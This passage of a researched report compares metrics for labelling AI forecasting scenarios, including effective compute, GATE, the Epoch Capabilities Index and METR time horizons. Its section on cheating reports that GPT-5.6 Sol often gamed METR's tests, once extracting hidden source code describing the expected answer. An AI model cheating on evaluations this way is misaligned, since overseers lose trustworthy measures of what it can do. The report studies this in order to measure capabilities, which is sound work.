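Training compute meets that condition because many routes lead to the same value. A company could train with ten times more compute by spending ten times as much. It could also wait about seven years for chips to become ten times cheaper per operation, at the rate of improvement Heim and Koessler cite. Separability is harder to judge because it depends on how much society determines the course of the technology. The same difficulty applies to the other candidate metrics.

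The effect of a given amount of training compute is known only for loss, and only while training methods stay much the same. Climate sensitivity is also uncertain, but it is broadly the same at every forcing level. The capability gained per FLOP differs from one model to the next, which is how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

The definition of a FLOP is stable, but there is no agreement on which operations count as training. Improvements in algorithms also change what a given number of FLOP can achieve. Article 51 of the AI Act allows for this by requiring the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

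## Effective compute as the common metric

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms:

E = C × A

Effective compute is A × C, where C is the training compute in FLOP and A is the factor by which the compute needed for a given performance has fallen since a reference date. If A is 10, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP, the amount its developer would have needed to reach the same performance at the reference date.

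OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier, but scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. From such comparisons, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year.

The factor A converts FLOP used with today's algorithms into the equivalent FLOP with the reference date's algorithms, just as methane's weight converts tonnes of methane into tonnes of CO₂-equivalent. A scenario author can then get the same effective compute from more chips or from better algorithms. But AI researchers disagree widely about A, whereas climate researchers get similar weights for methane once they agree on the period over which to count its warming.

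Differences in the growth of algorithmic efficiency (A) compound quickly. Suppose training compute grows 5 times a year and A grows 3 times. Effective compute then grows 15 times a year, or 15³ = 3,375 times in three years. If A grows 6 times a year, effective compute grows 30³ = 27,000 times over the same period. Both scenarios have the same chips and training runs, but their effective compute figures differ by a factor of eight.

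### How researchers estimate A

Early estimates came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown retrained well-known image classifiers and found that by 2019 developers needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) instead fits a statistical model to published results and finds that better algorithms double effective compute about every nine months, with a range of 4 to 25 months.

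Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the statistical approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and amount of training data. They assumed that better algorithms make each parameter and each token worth a constant percentage more every year, and fitted those percentages to the data. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, so A grew nearly threefold a year.

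*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark results instead of loss. Its method gives each model a capability score, S, and assumes a simple relationship with training compute:

S = k × ln C + b

The slope k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho, Denain and colleagues could estimate k for only three families of models, all from Meta, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, so A grows about sixfold a year.

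This figure depends heavily on k. The LLaMA 2 family gives growth of 4 times a year, and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20 times. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50 times. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, published a still higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For a given score on a benchmark index, the paper finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and measures how fast the compute needed fell. The median reduction across score levels is 16-fold per year, and an average with subjective weights is about 60-fold.

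The table shows what each estimate implies for effective compute over three years, assuming training compute grows fivefold each year. Epoch AI's figure is a best guess that includes post-training.

| Estimate | Performance measured | Yearly growth of A | Range | Growth of E in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss in predicting text | About 3 | 1.5–64, after an update of the data | 3,375 |
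| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability score from many benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 | 27,000 |
| Epoch AI | Judgment based on several studies | 10 | 2–50 | 125,000 |
| MIRI, median | Least compute to reach a benchmark score | 16 | 2–200, around a best guess of 20 | 512,000 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Least compute to reach a benchmark score | 60 | 2–200, around a best guess of 20 | 27 million |

### Why the estimates differ

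Part of the disagreement is over what counts as progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured only pre-training, while benchmark scores also reflect post-training, including the reasoning methods that improved models from late 2024 onward.

MIRI's estimate also differs in that it measures catch-up, which is how quickly later developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. One way to do this is to distil a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. But distillation does not let a developer go beyond the best teacher. A scenario about the most advanced models therefore cannot simply use the catch-up rate, and the last two rows of the table probably overstate growth at the frontier.

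The catch-up figures are also unstable: the requirement fell twofold a year at one score level and almost 30,000-fold at another. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected in the comments on the full post that such results show the method is unreliable. He also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. He withdrew that claim after a recalculation without them left the median at 16, although the weighted average fell to 44. Shah agreed that catch-up is faster than threefold a year.

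Progress at the frontier is hard to estimate because compute and algorithms improved together. Nobody in 2012 trained a model with the compute of 2023, so researchers have to infer how well the old algorithms would have done with it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist, pointed out that this could bias the estimate if developers with more compute also had better algorithms. A researcher who worked on the 2024 study concedes in the Epoch AI post that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than the study found.

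Better training data may explain much of what these studies call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI argues that developers have moved from unfiltered web pages to carefully processed and often synthetic text, some of it aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Whether a gain came from data or algorithms may not matter for a scenario label, but A would be too high if developers chose data that improve benchmark scores more than useful work.

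### Algorithms whose gains grow with scale

The formula E = C × A assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with older and newer methods. Most of the individual changes they tried saved less than half the compute, and the saving hardly depended on scale. The main exception was the move from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, the design behind current language models.

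A curve was fitted to the loss, L, of each design. The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable.

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's exponent is larger in magnitude, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a given transformer. A is the ratio of the two amounts of compute, with the LSTM as the reference. The table uses the published, rounded values.

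| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | LSTM compute for the same loss (FLOP) | A |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 4 × 10¹¹ | 0.4 |
| 9 × 10¹² | 9 × 10¹² | 1 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 15 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 220 |
| 10²² | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |

The curves cross near 10¹³ FLOP. Below that point the older design would be more efficient, and above it the transformer's advantage keeps growing. The transformer's efficiency gain is a factor of 15 in one training run and 3,200 in another, so no single value of A describes it.

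Only the row at 10¹⁶ FLOP is within the range of the fit, and the others are extrapolations. The largest transformer in the experiment had 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the innovations they considered, including the transformer, raised efficiency 3,360-fold by 2023. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An LSTM might also scale better if researchers put as much effort into tuning it as they have into transformers.

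Their total is below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had extrapolated for 2014 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the transformer and the better balance between parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed. The value of both changes grows with compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain from all the innovations could be only about 20-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had warned that their extrapolation ignored scale, and they had never observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

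The choice of reference date matters more if gains depend on scale. If one transformer is trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP and another with 10²², the second has 1,000 times the effective compute of the first when both are measured against an earlier transformer of the same design, but about 15,000 times as much when they are measured against an LSTM. Moving the starting year for radiative forcing from 1750 to 1850 would subtract the same amount from every pathway and leave the differences between them unchanged.

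Growth rates also depend on the reference architecture. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their efficiency multiplier grows by about 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs, but stays at 2 when they are compared with ordinary transformers.

The problem is most serious for scenario authors when compute and algorithms grow at different rates. Suppose an author assumes that a chip shortage stops training runs from growing in 2028, but that A continues to triple every year. If much of the past growth in A came from using the same algorithms at larger scale, growth in A should slow when compute growth does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the simple product misspecified for this reason. It describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms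 improve capability only if there is enough training compute to use them.

A team at the University of Chicago reached a similar conclusion from a review of earlier research and some small experiments. The team's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, from Epoch AI, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

The evidence is mixed. Epoch AI points out that capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. It also notes that Gundlach and colleagues' conclusions extend about five orders of magnitude beyond their experiments.

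### Inferring the metric from its own effect

Researchers can count FLOP but cannot observe A directly. They take the improvement in performance, subtract the part that extra compute would explain, and attribute the rest to algorithms and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this to total factor productivity, which economists calculate as the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain.

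The method of Ho, Denain and colleagues makes the circularity easy to see. If b₀ is the quality of algorithms at the reference date, then A is e^((b − b₀)/k). Multiplying this by the training compute gives

E = e^((S − b₀)/k)

Training compute cancels out of the equation, so effective compute is the capability score on a different scale. An author could calculate it for a closed model without knowing how much compute its developer used.

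GPT-5 scores 2.65 in its high-effort setting, and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. With a slope k of 0.168, GPT-5 has about 28 times the effective compute of GPT-4.5. Effective compute therefore ranks GPT-5 higher, as expected, while training compute probably does not. But this ranking comes entirely from the benchmark scores, so it is not evidence that effective compute predicts capability. The size of the gap is also uncertain, since it is 16-fold with the slope of LLaMA 2 and 106-fold with the slope of LLaMA 3.1.

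Physicists calculate the forcing from CO₂ without using the temperature record, so they can check whether the planet warms as expected. If they had defined forcing as whatever caused the observed warming, the expected and observed warming would always match.

Experiments can partly avoid this problem. A developer could train small models with old and new algorithms, measure A from the difference, and use it to predict the performance of a much larger model. Training the larger model would then test the prediction. Gundlach and colleagues measured A in controlled experiments of this kind, but at small scales and for loss rather than useful capabilities. For algorithms that no one has invented yet, a scenario author can only assume a value of A.

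### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

Despite these problems, economists and forecasters have built models around effective compute, because it links spending on AI to what AI can do. Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework, published in 2023, was an influential early example. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the framework predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

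Davidson introduced the FLOP gap, the distance in powers of ten between the effective compute at which AI begins to affect the economy significantly and the amount needed to automate every task. A wider gap means a slower transition for the same growth in effective compute.

Epoch AI adopted the FLOP gap in *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Epoch calls it an integrated assessment model, the type of model used in climate research. GATE works through the following steps.

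1. **Investment.** An imaginary planner divides economic output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on hardware and software. The aim is the highest value of consumption over time, with future consumption counting for less. Chips cost more per unit if the planner buys them quickly, because factories take time to build, and about 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.
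2. **Effective compute.** The model multiplies the usable stock of compute by software efficiency, which starts at 1. Better software improves every existing chip, whereas better hardware designs improve only new chips.
3. **Training and inference.** The planner divides effective compute between training larger models and running them. Extra inference can partly make up for less training. In one of Epoch AI's examples, 100 times more inference has the same effect as 10 times more training, which raises a run of 10³⁰ effective FLOP to the equivalent of 10³¹.
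4. **Automated tasks.** Once effective compute passes the lower end of the FLOP gap, the share of tasks that AI can perform rises in a straight line with its logarithm. At the upper end, AI can do all of them.
5. **Output.** Inference compute determines how many "digital workers" perform the automated tasks. AI and human labour combine with capital to produce output, and the planner reinvests some of it in AI.

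Invented values can illustrate the fourth step. Suppose AI can already do 10% of tasks, full automation takes 10³⁵ effective FLOP, and the FLOP gap is five powers of ten. Automation then starts to rise at 10³⁰ effective FLOP, and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 18 percentage points. Halfway across the gap, at about 3 × 10³² effective FLOP, AI can do 55% of tasks. Crossing the gap takes 4.3 years if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and 3.4 years if it grows 30-fold. If algorithms don't improve and compute grows fivefold a year, it takes 7.2 years. In GATE, the growth rate varies with investment.

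GATE is a tool for comparing assumptions, so its results depend on the values a user enters. Its central result is a feedback loop in which automation raises output, and the extra output pays for more AI and more automation, so growth can accelerate. Epoch AI reports that whether displaced workers move to other tasks or leave the labour force typically makes only a modest difference to output growth. It also expects slower investment and automation if the model's planner is uncertain about how much compute automation needs.

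Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and does not capture gains that vary with scale. The model also leaves out the availability and quality of data. Its economic part assumes a fixed list of tasks, so AI creates no new kinds of work, and it assumes no productivity growth unrelated to AI. Investment is chosen by a planner acting for the whole of society, who may invest quite differently from competing companies.

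A more basic weakness is that no one has observed how much effective compute full automation needs. Climate modellers can estimate sensitivity from past temperatures and the physics of feedbacks, whereas GATE's users have to choose both the final threshold and the width of the gap. The model will also reach the threshold too early if algorithms improve less at a fixed scale than the software equation assumes.

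Even so, effective compute links two of GATE's modules much as forcing links integrated assessment models to climate models. The AI development module passes a quantity of effective compute to the automation module, and Epoch AI says economists can use the first module in models with quite different assumptions about automation and growth.

### Effective compute against five conditions

Effective compute gives hardware and algorithms one unit, but their contributions do not simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from several improvements separately and multiplied them to get 21.7-fold. When they made all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9-fold. Radiative forcing has a similar problem when gases absorb the same wavelengths, but physicists have formulas to correct for it.

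**Sufficiency.** Epoch AI calls effective compute a "sufficient statistic" for tracking AI capabilities. This is more defensible than the same claim about training compute, because effective compute includes better algorithms. But the mix of compute and algorithms behind a given value still affects who can reach it. A developer could get 10²⁸ effective FLOP from 10²⁷ FLOP with A at 10, or from 10²⁵ FLOP with A at 1,000. At the prices Heim and Koessler use, the first run costs about $700 million and the second about $7 million. Many more organizations could afford the second, so the risks of misuse would differ.

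Effective compute meets the condition of having many routes to the same value, since developers can use larger budgets, cheaper chips or better algorithms. If the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, however, some combinations of very little compute and very efficient algorithms may be impossible.

Effective compute meets the condition of a known response less well than radiative forcing does, even if one accepts a wide range for climate sensitivity. Its effect on benchmark scores is known largely because researchers use those scores to estimate A. Its effect on automation matters more for scenarios, but each modeller has to assume what that effect is.

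**Stable definition.** The formula can stay the same for decades, but its values depend on the reference algorithm, the performance measure and the latest estimate of A. If readers accepted Epoch AI's tenfold figure, an author who assumed threefold growth in 2024 would now have to relabel the scenario, even though its storyline had not changed. Publishing C and the assumptions behind A separately would at least let others recalculate the label, as climate researchers can for an old forcing pathway.

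## Capability indices and time horizons as the common metric

Researchers infer effective compute largely from benchmark scores, so a scenario author could instead label scenarios directly by what AI systems can do. The OECD's nine indicators do this with levels from 1 to 5. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon come directly from test results. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, and the time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete. Both measure a result of compute and algorithms, much as temperature is a result of forcing.

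### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Benchmarks differ in difficulty, and developers rarely test every model on all of them. A score of 60% on an easy test may show less ability than 30% on a hard one. Epoch AI deals with this by using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

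P is a model's predicted score on a benchmark, from 0 to 1. C is the model's capability, its ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope, α, determines how quickly the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, C − D is 4.6 on both benchmarks. The model's predicted score on ARC-AGI is 1/(1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)), or 72%. Its predicted score on WeirdML is only 59% because the slope is lower.

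| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The formula also converts a benchmark score into an estimated ECI. Scores of 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML both imply an ECI of about 150, so Epoch AI can compare a model tested only on ARC-AGI with one tested only on WeirdML.

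Real results never agree this neatly, so Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the whole collection of scores. The scores come from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to receive an ECI. Most models' ECIs have a 90% interval. The method doesn't use training compute or release dates, so it also works for closed models.

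### Why differences can be read but ratios cannot

Capability and difficulty appear in the formula only as C − D. The predicted scores would stay the same if Epoch AI added 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if it doubled them all and halved every slope. The data therefore can't determine where zero is or how large a point is, so Epoch AI sets both by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, put zero at the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark, so GPT-5 scores 2.65 on their scale.

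Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 11% more than GPT-5's 150. If Epoch AI had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0 and GPT-5 at 1, Astra would score 1.8, 80% more than GPT-5. Neither percentage is meaningful, because each depends on where the scale puts zero, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. But on both scales, the step from GPT-5 to Astra is 0.8 times as large as the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

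Comparisons of growth rates are valid for the same reason, because the size of a point cancels out when one rate is divided by the other. METR used Anthropic's version of the index to study the company's progress in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8.

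Epoch AI's *FAQ* makes a stronger claim, that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the index gets its intervals from modelling assumptions, as IQ does. A little algebra supports the objection. Replace every capability C with X = 2^(C/5) and every difficulty D with Y = 2^(D/5). The formula becomes

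P = X^β / (X^β + Y^β)

where β is the old slope multiplied by 5/ln 2. Every predicted score is the same as before, so no benchmark result could favour one version over the other. On the ECI scale, the steps from 110 to 130 and from 130 to 150 are equal. On the new scale, each step multiplies X by 16, so the second adds 16 times as many units as the first. A scenario author can rely on the order of two ECI scores, but "equal progress" between two pairs of models depends on accepting the logistic curve as the natural one.

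### One ability or several

The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Researchers check this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second average that explains the most of what remains, and so on.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that three components explained about 97% of the variation in scores on a set of standard benchmarks. The first was a general average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasized mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Within each family of models, the components rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

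A single component explains less of the variation, about half, in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses a larger and more varied collection of scores. The analysis includes only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and it fills in missing scores from similar cases, which may make the results look more uniform than they are. The main benchmarks in the first component all have positive weights of similar size, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others.

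The second component is only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It is named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. GPT-5 was among the five lowest.

Correlations between pairs of benchmarks also suggest a strong common factor. Epoch AI found median correlations between 0.68 and 0.79, both within and across benchmark categories. However, Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are closely correlated among children aged 3 to 15 because both increase with age, and the correlation would mostly disappear among children of the same age.

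Other researchers have disagreed on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two studies from 2023, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found one. It attributes the disagreement partly to the choice of tests, and notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that covered most aspects of human intelligence.

For models close to the frontier, the choice of tests can reverse a ranking. Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 when Lee uses only software engineering benchmarks. Astra's score for mathematics is 170. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2025, when Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark, and lower on one that involves images, than their general scores predicted.

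Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics. The difference matters for scenarios set in the 2030s because, in a contingent world, a developer could raise its models' ECI after it stopped investing in some skills, even if those skills did not improve. An index that describes the models of 2026 well could therefore be misleading for later ones.

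### How METR measures a time horizon

METR expresses capability in human working time, using a method Fox describes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. METR first records how long human experts take to complete a range of tasks. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and estimates how the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that probability reaches a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%.

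The fitted curve is logistic, as in the ECI, but it uses the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. It can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^s)

In the equation P = 1/(1 + (t/H)^s), P is the probability of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and s determines how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has an H of 4 hours and an s of 1. On a one-hour task, t/H is 0.25, so P is 1/1.25, or 80%, which makes the model's 80% horizon one hour. On a 16-hour task, t/H is 4 and P is 20%. If s were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be 4 hours, but the 80% horizon would be only 15 minutes. Two models can therefore have the same horizon at one success rate but very different horizons at another.

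People who know nothing about benchmarks can still understand hours of work. A manager can't do much with an ECI of 150, but can think about which four-hour tasks to delegate. Hours also have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one time horizon is twice as long as another.

The two measures are closely related. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's data to find a formula that predicts time horizon from capability score, and tested it on the rest. The scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

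### Software tasks and other work

METR's tasks are mainly in software, which is easier to check automatically than most work. They are also tidier than real assignments, and the human completion times depend on who does the tasks. Naam explains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster.

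Naam compares time horizons predicted from the ECI with the results of AI agents on internal work at OpenAI and Google. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The predicted horizons were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. These figures are evidence against using a benchmark horizon as a direct estimate of what AI can do at work, though companies do not choose their internal tasks to serve as a balanced test.

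OpenAI's figures also show how much a time horizon depends on the chosen success rate. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours in March and 46% in the latest data. For tasks lasting 4 to 8 hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The table shows the curve above fitted to each pair of results, using the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

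| | March 2026 | Latest data |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon (calculated) | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon (calculated) | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon hardly changed, so the apparent rate of progress depends heavily on which success rate is used. The figures are rough because each curve comes from only two points and extends well below the shortest tasks in the data. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved.

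Success also varies widely with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A time horizon for "research work" averages over both kinds of task.

A model's time horizon also depends on how it is allowed to work on the task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests Astra on a separate set of short tasks without letting it write out its reasoning, and estimates a 50% horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon is about a human working week with METR's usual approach. The tasks also differ, so the gap is not due only to written reasoning.

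### Revisions to old scores

A scenario label should still mean the same thing ten years later, but METR has already revised its time horizons once without any change in the models. In January 2026 it replaced the first version of its measure with Time Horizon 1.1, which has more tasks and new test software. METR (2026) reports that the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11% respectively.

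The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's rose by a factor of 2.4 to 3.6, depending on the version. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Over three years, the old trend implies about 100-fold growth in time horizons, and the new trend implies about 330-fold growth.

The ECI also changes as data arrive. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new results for one model can slightly shift another's score, and it says it may revisit the two reference models. The scores also depend on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any information. OpenAI and Anthropic each have their own version of the index, so a score of 170 may not mean the same thing in both.

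An imaginary model in a scenario has no benchmark results, so nobody can recalculate its score when the index changes. Scenario writers could partly avoid this problem by measuring progress against pairs of real models, as Ho and colleagues do when they describe o1-mini as half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. Such a description would still hold if the index's zero point or unit changed, but not if a revision moved GPT-4 and GPT-5 closer together.

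### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so its scores no longer separate them. Under the ECI formula, on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, a model needs about 0.2 more ECI points to go from 50% to 51%, but more than 3 to go from 98% to 99%. Near the top, a few badly written questions can therefore hide a large difference in capability or create an apparent one.

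OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of very difficult mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (the latest series of ARC puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench. None of these tests can measure how much better Astra's successors are.

Time horizons have the same weakness, because when a model completes nearly all the tasks, its results give little indication of how long a task it could do. METR says in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the original tasks took its human contractors 8 hours or less, and that it must build longer ones. This gets expensive, since confirming that a task takes weeks requires someone to work on it for that long.

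METR published an updated set of tasks in November 2026, on which Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In the full title of their post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

### Cheating and test software

In June, METR (2026) had trouble assigning GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon because the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

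| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of between four and five doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule shifts the estimate by about a year and a half of progress. Each rule has some justification. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task as set, but it might have solved it honestly if it had tried. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

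Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages its memory and tools. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came with a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers can't use. Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral Standard harness. The neutral harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies. But customers with the better harness have a better system, so an author describing what people can do with AI might prefer the higher figure.

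The choice of method matters far less for a climate scenario, since no accepted way of calculating forcing would turn 2.6 W/m² into 8.5.

### Linking new tests to old ones

Supporters of capability indices can reply that no single benchmark has to last. If researchers run some models on both an old benchmark and a new one, they can place the new one on the existing scale. Epoch AI says in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* that this is why the index lets it track trends over longer periods.

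In an invented example of this linking, two models have ECIs of 150 and 160 from older benchmarks and score 30% and 50% on a new one. The second result puts the new benchmark's difficulty at 160. The first then gives a slope of 0.085, which is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, divided by the 10 points between the models. If a later model scores 70% on the new benchmark, its ECI is 160 + 0.85/0.085, or 170. The later model doesn't have to be run on the older benchmarks, which might be too easy for it to be informative.

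Linking two tests requires enough models with useful scores on both. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them. More data can correct this. METR can also retest older models on new tasks, as it did for Time Horizon 1.1, so a revised set of time horizons can at least be internally consistent.

More data cannot correct for a change in what the tests measure. Suppose the new benchmark in the example tests judgment instead of mathematics. The formula gives each model only one capability value, so it treats a low score as a sign that the test is hard, even if the model lacks a separate skill. When a developer later trains a model in judgment, its ECI rises as if it had also become better at mathematics, and the score does not show which ability improved.

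Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added open-ended tasks as well as longer ones. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. If a model can do a week of programming but not an afternoon of judging research ideas, a time horizon of "a week" describes only part of what it can do, and a figure that combined the two kinds of task would be accurate for neither.

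*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* also tests the single scale, by adding human results to the data. It finds that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI. No single order of difficulty fits both groups, so it gives each test-taker four ability scores. Four scores describe models better than one, but an author would then have to decide how to rank a model that leads on two and trails on the others.

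### The index and the time horizon against five conditions

| Condition | Epoch Capabilities Index | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity | Not met | Not met |
| Sufficiency | Partly met | Partly met, mainly for software |
| Many routes | Met | Met |
| Known response | Good for benchmarks, weak for real work | Good for similar tasks, weak for messier work |
| Stable definition | Weak | Stable unit, unstable values |

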